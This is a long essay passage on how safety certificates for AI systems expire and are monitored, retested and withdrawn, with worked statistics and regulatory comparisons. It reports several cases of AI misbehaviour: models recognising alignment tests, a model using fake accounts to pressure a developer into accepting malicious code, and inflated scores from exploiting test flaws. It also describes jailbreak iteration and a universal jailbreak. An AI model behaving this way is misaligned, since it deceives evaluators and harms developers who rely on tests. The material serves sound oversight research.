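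The second objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In an evaluation of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI describes, the testing organisation Apollo told the model in effect that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52 percent of these samples, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

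Let f be the model's failure rate in ordinary use and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it never fails a test that it recognises, the measured failure rate is

(1 − r) × f.

If a model fails in 4 percent of ordinary uses and recognises none of the tests, its measured failure rate is also 4 percent. If a new version recognises half the tests and passes those, the measured rate falls to 2 percent without any improvement in ordinary use. If the failure rate in ordinary use also doubles to 8 percent, the measured rate stays at 4 percent and the fixed test set does not reveal the increase.

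In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code, and used fake accounts to add to the pressure. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

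Test recognition matters less when the model's weights have not changed, because the same model should recognise the same prompts as tests about as often each time. Repeated tests can therefore still reveal a new fault in the surrounding software, but they are much less reliable for comparing one version of the model with the next. Developers can build tests from real conversations, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary use, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. A sample of real use, labelled by people, avoids the problem but may contain too few serious failures to estimate how often they occur.

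### Attackers who learn a fixed safeguard

Attackers can make a certificate false while every part of the certified object stays the same. The filter misses 0.7 percent of harmful requests on average, but an attacker can keep rewording one request until it gets through. If each version has an independent 0.7 percent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure. A version that works once will normally work every time.

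The first attacker has almost no effect on the overall miss rate, but the method can spread. Suppose one harmful request in 10,000 uses a phrasing that always gets through, and that share doubles every week. The miss rate passes 2 percent after about seven weeks. With 100 labelled harmful requests a week and a threshold of 13.8, the CUSUM designed for a 4 percent miss rate raises an alarm after about eleven weeks, ignoring random fluctuations. By then, a fifth of harmful requests use the phrasing. Monitoring the filter's scores may not help, because successful attacks can look like harmless requests.

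A red team that keeps searching could find the phrasing before it spreads, but only if it has the same resources as the attackers. For example, OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5, experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had provided. They then used a coding agent to build a harness that applied the method automatically over long conversations. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about less capable attackers.

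The same red team can also get a different result a year later, because better AI tools make attacks easier. A certificate based on 100 hours of unsuccessful attacks should therefore state which tools the attackers had. Blocking each new attack helps, but it also changes the filter, so the company has to check that the new version still catches everything else.

### Arguments from limited ability

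Some safety cases argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A developer who makes this argument doesn't need to prove that the model has good intentions or that every safeguard works. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

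Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the safety claim will lose much of its support as models become more capable.

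Ability can also rise without any change in the weights. In a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness preserved important information from earlier steps. A developer who certifies that a model can't complete an attack has therefore shown only that it can't do so with a particular harness and budget. Users can use a better harness or a larger budget, and a fall in the price of computing is enough to make larger budgets common.

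#### When the tests are too easy

A developer can monitor this kind of certificate by measuring the model's ability, but only while the tests are hard enough. Once a model solves nearly every task, further progress hardly changes its score. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor decisions on a more open-ended task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

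Cheating can inflate estimates of a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how late a warning can come. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, almost four months later. The threshold comes well before catastrophe, so the delay did not make the models dangerous, but a claim that they were below it may have been false for all of that time.

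Developers can limit a safety argument to models up to a stated level of ability. Anthropic's February report, for example, covered models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate. Such a limit is better than an indefinite claim, but it only works if someone can tell whether the next model is more capable. The comparison should also include the harness, since an old model with better tools may no longer be the less capable system.

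### Learning during deployment

Most deployed language models have fixed weights between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights changed with use. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that learns from users' corrections. CodeBot might learn how to exploit security flaws from conversations with legitimate researchers, or learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less often. Its earlier safety tests would then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody had attacked it or released a new version.

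The article distinguishes continual learning, which changes a model's weights, from memory, in which the model looks up stored information and its weights stay fixed. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This difference matters for repairing a model, but less for detecting that it has changed. An agent that saves notes on how to complete a difficult task can also become more capable than the one the developer tested, so its certificate may need to limit what it can remember. The article said in January that large-scale continual learning in the most advanced models was still some way off, but memory is already common.

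One of the article's proposals is to require a new evaluation when a model has changed too much since it was tested, but the threshold is hard to choose. Checking whether the model is identical to the tested version would raise an alarm after almost every update, and a small change in the weights may do more harm than a large one. Another proposal is to monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, but according to the article, mature tools for tracking them as the model learns don't exist yet.

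Regular behaviour tests are more practical. The article warns that the model might learn from the tests themselves, but the operator can avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it. The copy has to be recent. If CodeBot initially complies with 0.7 percent of harmful requests and learning adds 0.02 percentage points a day, its compliance rate exceeds a 2 percent limit after 65 days. Ignoring sampling error, a test every 30 days would detect this on day 90, and a weekly test on day 70.

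## Deciding whether to keep, retest, restrict or withdraw a system

When a test suggests that CodeBot now complies with too many harmful requests, its operator has to decide whether to keep the system running, retest it, restrict it or withdraw it. The operator can't decide from the test result alone, because it may be a false alarm and every option has drawbacks.

### How often an alarm is real

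In the mammography study, the monitor averaged 293 days between false alarms. Suppose a hospital uses that monitor, and its AI tool undergoes a harmful change every two years (730 days) on average. If the monitor raises one alarm for every harmful change, the share of alarms that are real is

(1/730) ÷ (1/730 + 1/293) = 293/1,023, or about 29 percent.

Only 29 percent of the alarms are real, even though the monitor catches every harmful change. That share depends on how often harmful changes happen as well as on the monitor. With one harmful change every ten years, only 7 percent of alarms would be real. If one benign change a year also sets off the monitor, the share falls from the original 29 percent to 18 percent.

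The hospital can increase the share of alarms that are real by raising the alarm threshold. With one false alarm every 1,000 days, 58 percent of alarms would be real. By a standard approximation for CUSUM, the higher threshold would delay detection of a 1.5 standard deviation shift by only about a day.

It also helps to run a quick check after the alarm, such as having a radiologist reread a few dozen recent images. If the check finds a problem after 80 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones, finding a problem raises the probability that the alarm is real from 29 to 76 percent, and finding none lowers it to 8 percent.

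### When to suspend during a retest

Let q be the probability that the alarm is real. Let H be the expected harm, if it is real, from running the tool until the retest is finished, and let C be the cost of suspending the tool for that time. If the hospital keeps the tool running, its expected loss is qH. If it suspends the tool, it loses C whether or not the alarm is real. It should therefore suspend if

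qH > C, or equivalently H/C > 1/q.

With q at 29 percent, 1/q is about 3.5, so the hospital should suspend the tool if the harm would be more than 3.5 times the cost of suspension. Suppose the retest takes ten days, and reading the mammograms without the tool during that time costs an extra $20,000. If a faulty tool would do $100,000 worth of harm in those ten days, the ratio is 5, and suspension is the better choice. The expected loss from continuing is about $29,000, compared with $20,000 for suspending.

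The hospital should suspend the tool at any ratio above 1.3 after a positive quick check, but only above 12 after a negative one. If the retest then confirms that the certificate has expired, q is close to 1, and the hospital should withdraw the tool if its continuing harm exceeds its benefit and no one can repair it. Suspension and withdrawal are separate decisions, as they were for the RotaShield vaccine.

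#### Severity, reversibility and fallbacks

More severe harm raises H, so weaker evidence can justify suspending a tool that can cause deaths than one that wastes time. H should count the harm that remains after any correction, plus the cost of the correction. If the hospital could reread the ten days of mammograms for $5,000 and correct 80 percent of the harm in time, H would fall from $100,000 to $25,000. The ratio would be 1.25, and the hospital could keep the tool running during the retest.

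A safe fallback lowers C. If an older version of the tool could take over at a cost of $5,000, suspension would be worthwhile for any H above about $17,500. But the older version may have the same fault. An earlier request filter, for instance, would probably miss the new slang too. H includes only the harm that switching would prevent, so in that case H would be small.

#### When people disagree about the harm

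Now suppose an alarm about the request filter again has a 29 percent chance of being real. Taking the chat model offline for the retest would cost $1 million. The company's staff estimate that a failed filter would cause $2 million in harm over that time, while outside experts estimate $50 million. Under the rule, the company should keep the model running if it uses the staff estimate and suspend it if it uses the outside estimate. If the company takes a weighted average of the two, it should suspend the model if the outside estimate gets a weight of more than about 3 percent.

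This makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anyone who names a large enough harm can force a suspension after every alarm, however unreliable the monitor. The company loses money during a suspension, so it has an incentive to understate the harm. The two sides should therefore agree on the estimate and write down their reasoning before deployment, when nobody is yet defending a particular decision.

A narrower response can also reduce the disagreement. If blocking all questions about biology costs $50,000 and prevents 90 percent of the harm, it is worthwhile under both estimates. The experts would still want to suspend the rest of the service, but the harm in dispute would be a tenth as large.

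### Warning limits and action limits

A monitor can have two thresholds, a low one that triggers inexpensive checks and a high one that triggers restrictions. Quality engineers often draw a warning limit on a control chart at two standard deviations and an action limit at three. The same idea works for the filter's CUSUM, which monitors for a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 4 percent.

The action limit can be the tuned threshold of 8.5, which has an average run length of about a million labels and detects the rise after roughly 1,000. A warning threshold of 4 would detect the rise after about 400 labels, though a filter that misses exactly 2 percent would trigger a false warning about every 10,000 labels, or every two years at 100 labels a week.

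At 100 labels a week, the warning comes after four weeks and the alarm after ten. If the company labels 400 requests a week after the warning, the alarm comes at five and a half weeks instead. The company can also respond to the warning by comparing file hashes, checking that every safeguard is running and gathering requests for a retest. It loses little by taking these steps if the warning is false.

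The company should decide in advance how to respond to warnings and alarms. For instance, an engineer might act on a warning without needing permission, while an alarm would automatically block the riskiest topics until someone outside the product team agreed to unblock them.

### An automatic controller

Lamaakal and colleagues automated this kind of graded response in their system, Drift2Act. It first uses unlabelled data, and any labels that have arrived, to estimate which kind of drift is under way. The possibilities are no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers, or a change confined to one group. It then labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. The bound determines which of seven actions are available:

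| Action | Cost in the tests | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Bound within the limit |
| Adjust the model's confidence | 0.2 | Bound within the limit |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs | 1.0 | Bound within the limit |
| Request more labels | 0.05 per label | Bound within the limit |
| Hand cases to people | 0.3 | Bound above the limit |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 | Bound above the limit, at most once every 400 steps |
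| Retrain | 12.0 | Bound above the limit, at most once every 800 steps |

Within the limit, the controller compares the expected benefit of each action with its drawbacks. For example, it tends to adapt the model if the inputs have changed and to request labels if the correct answers have changed. Above the limit, it hands cases over immediately and schedules a return to an earlier version, or retraining if that is not possible.

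The guarantee is that, with 95 percent probability over the whole deployment, the system never makes automatic predictions while its average error over a recent window exceeds the limit. This holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of that window. In the tests, the limit was 20 percent, the window held 1,024 cases, and labels arrived 50 steps late. Averaging over that many cases makes detection slow. If the error rate jumped from 5 to 60 percent, the average would pass 20 percent only after about 280 cases, and the labels needed to detect this would arrive 50 steps later.

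The table shows results for a stream of tissue slides from different hospitals.

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Hand over cases when the model is unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
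| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Drift2Act kept the error rate within the limit at less than half the cost of constant adaptation. It intervened unnecessarily in 10 percent of steps, compared with 82 percent for constant adaptation. Recovery took 54 steps when labels arrived immediately and 78 when they arrived 100 steps late.

However, the published formula does not explain these results. The controller labels at most 64 cases at a time, and for 64 labels the formula adds at least 31 percentage points to the observed error rate. The bound would therefore exceed the 20 percent limit even if the model made no errors, and the controller would hand over cases at every step. Pooling labels from earlier batches could help, but by step 1,000 the formula requires about 370 labels with no model errors. At the listed prices, the total cost of 24.6 would pay for at most 492 labels in the whole stream.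 The experiment therefore supports combining an error bound with graded actions, but it is weak evidence that the stated guarantee works in practice.

### What makes a retest valid

A retest has to use fresh data. The batch that set off the alarm is unusual by definition, so the next one will probably look better even if nobody has fixed anything. For example, a filter whose long-run miss rate stays at 2.5 percent of harmful requests may miss 6 percent in the batch that sets off the alarm and average 2.5 percent in later batches. Data that engineers used to develop or choose a repair are also unsuitable, because the repair may work only on those cases.

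The company also needs to know what caused the alarm, or its retest may leave out the conditions that triggered it. For example, Claude Code's agent lost its old reasoning after an hour of inactivity, and a test that always began a new session would have missed the fault. If investigators find no cause, the alarm may have been false, but they should still retest under the conditions in which it occurred.

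#### Successive revisions

In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) developed a procedure for certifying a series of revisions. An AI system proposes changes to a monitoring rule, such as how soon a nurse must respond to a low-oxygen alarm, and a separate program, the governor, decides whether to adopt each one. The governor fixes the candidate change before collecting any test data and counts only cases that begin afterward. As results come in, it updates a bound on the success rate that stays valid however often it is checked, and it adopts the change once the bound reaches the required rate.

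In simulations with a required success rate of 90 percent, Lanotte tested candidates whose true rate was 89.9 percent. An ordinary test, repeated after each result, wrongly accepted 190 of 1,000, while the governor's bound accepted none. But for candidates with a true rate of 98 percent, the bound needed a median of 1,461 cases, compared with 240 for an exact test that assumes independent cases.

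The governor also tests a protected group of cases separately. In a simulation with 30,000 hospital alarms, about a tenth were critical. A proposed rule had a success rate of 95.3 percent overall but only 60.8 percent on critical alarms. A test of the overall rate accepted the rule after 3,321 cases, while a joint test of both rates never did. The separate test is slow when the group is small. With its bound, the governor needs 928 critical cases without a failure to show a success rate of at least 90 percent. If critical cases are 1 percent of the total, that requires about 92,800 cases overall.

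#### A shared error budget

Each retest gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. In the earlier example, a filter with a miss rate of 2.1 percent had a 4.2 percent chance of passing the exact test on 149 requests. If the company develops ten equally bad versions and tests each one on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 35 percent.

Lanotte handles this by dividing a lifetime error allowance among the versions, for example by giving each one half as much as the version before. With a 5 percent allowance, the filter's first test gets 2.5 percent. This adds surprisingly few test requests for the filter. The first version must catch all of 183 harmful requests, and each later version needs about 34 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 492.

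The procedure allows one attempt for each version in use. If a candidate never passes, the governor keeps the current version indefinitely. That is reasonable when the current version is safe, but not when its certificate has expired, so a company that adopts this procedure still needs the suspension rule to decide what to do in the meantime.

#### Restarting the monitor

Once a repaired system passes its retest, the company should reset the monitor. Otherwise, a CUSUM would keep its old value and raise another alarm almost immediately, and a control chart would compare the new version with the old one's baseline. Resetting the monitor before the system passes would throw away evidence of a problem that may still exist.

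If labels take 30 days to arrive, those that come in during the first month after a repair describe the old version. Lanotte's procedure ties every case to the version under which it began, and the company should do the same with its labels. If the monitor has a lifetime limit on false alarms, that limit has to cover all the restarts together.

### Expiry in current rules

A certificate can end on a fixed date, after a specified event such as a change to the system, or when evidence shows that its claim is false. Current rules combine these conditions in different ways.

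#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses all three. An independent organisation called a notified body checks some high-risk systems and issues certificates for them. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, and up to four years for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics. The provider can apply for an extension, which requires a new assessment according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*.

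As published in 2024, the Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and described in advance do not count, so a system that keeps learning can change in those ways without a new assessment. The provider must also collect data on how the system performs throughout its life.

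If a system no longer complies, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem, and the provider can appeal that decision. National market surveillance authorities can order the system off the market.

Under the 2024 text, providers of most stand-alone systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance. These systems have no certificate from a notified body, so the four-year limit on certificates doesn't apply to them.

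In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems this summer, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

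Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the amendment also clarified a grace period for them. In the original text, the rules apply to most existing systems only after a significant change in their design. A system could therefore become unsafe because its users changed, without meeting that condition.

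#### Medical devices in the United States

The main US rule for AI medical devices generally requires a new application when the manufacturer wants to make a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effects they could have. By approving the plan, the FDA in effect approves the retest in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

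FDA authorisations normally have no end date, and the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital's patients change but the device stays the same, the plan requires a retest only if the manufacturer wrote one in. Separately, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. A hospital can also stop using a device at any time.

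#### Frontier developers' policies

Companies that build the most advanced models set many of their own triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of their policies. Nine specified when or how often to evaluate models, and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. The usual condition is that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI's policy, for example, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks.

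Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR included, called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The six-month trigger was useful because a model's abilities can rise without a new release.

Under these policies, the developer usually decides whether to withdraw a model. A promise not to launch an unsafe model doesn't cover what the company will do if a model already in use becomes unsafe. All twelve policies allow for updates, so a developer can change a trigger before it applies. California's Senate Bill 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

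| Rules | Fixed date | Event | Evidence | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Four or five years, if a notified body issued a certificate | Substantial modification | Monitoring by the provider | Provider or national authority; the notified body can withdraw the certificate |
| US medical devices | Normally none | Significant change outside the approved plan | Reports of harm and malfunctions | Manufacturer, hospital or FDA |
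| Frontier developers' policies | Intervals in some policies | Large increase in computing power, in some policies | A dangerous level of ability | Usually the developer |

### The case for and against fixed dates

A fixed date for recertification applies even when no monitor has raised an alarm. Retesting can therefore catch changes in the correct answers that a label-free monitor would miss, or a safeguard that stopped running without anyone noticing. The date also puts the burden on the company to show again that the system is safe, and a regulator can enforce it without access to the company's data.

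Choosing an expiry date is difficult. If harmful changes come at random every two years on average, the chance of getting through four years without one is only about 14 percent. Without monitoring, a certificate that no longer holds would often remain in force for years. For a system that changes every week, a four-year term is almost irrelevant, because event triggers will apply long before the term ends.

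Very short terms waste money and encourage routine renewals. A simple calculation gives a reasonable compromise. Let K be the cost of a retest, r the number of harmful changes per day, and h the harm per day while a change goes undetected. With a retest every P days, a change goes undetected for P/2 days on average, so the total cost per day is

K/P + rhP/2.

This is lowest when P = √(2K/(rh)). In the hospital example, h is $10,000 and r is 1/730, so if a scheduled retest costs $20,000, the best interval is about 54 days. A monitor that quickly catches nine out of ten harmful changes cuts r to a tenth of its value in this formula, which lengthens the best interval to about 171 days. Scheduled retests are still needed to catch the remaining changes.

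The calculation assumes that every retest detects the fault and that r and h are known. If attackers are active or the system's abilities are growing quickly, r is probably rising and the interval should be shorter. A certificate can also combine the triggers, ending after 171 days, after any change it does not cover, or when the monitor's alarm is confirmed, whichever comes first.

An expiry date is useful only if someone can carry out the retest in time. The EU had to postpone its deadlines when standards and assessment bodies weren't ready. If thousands of certificates expired together, regulators could face similar pressure to extend them without a proper retest.
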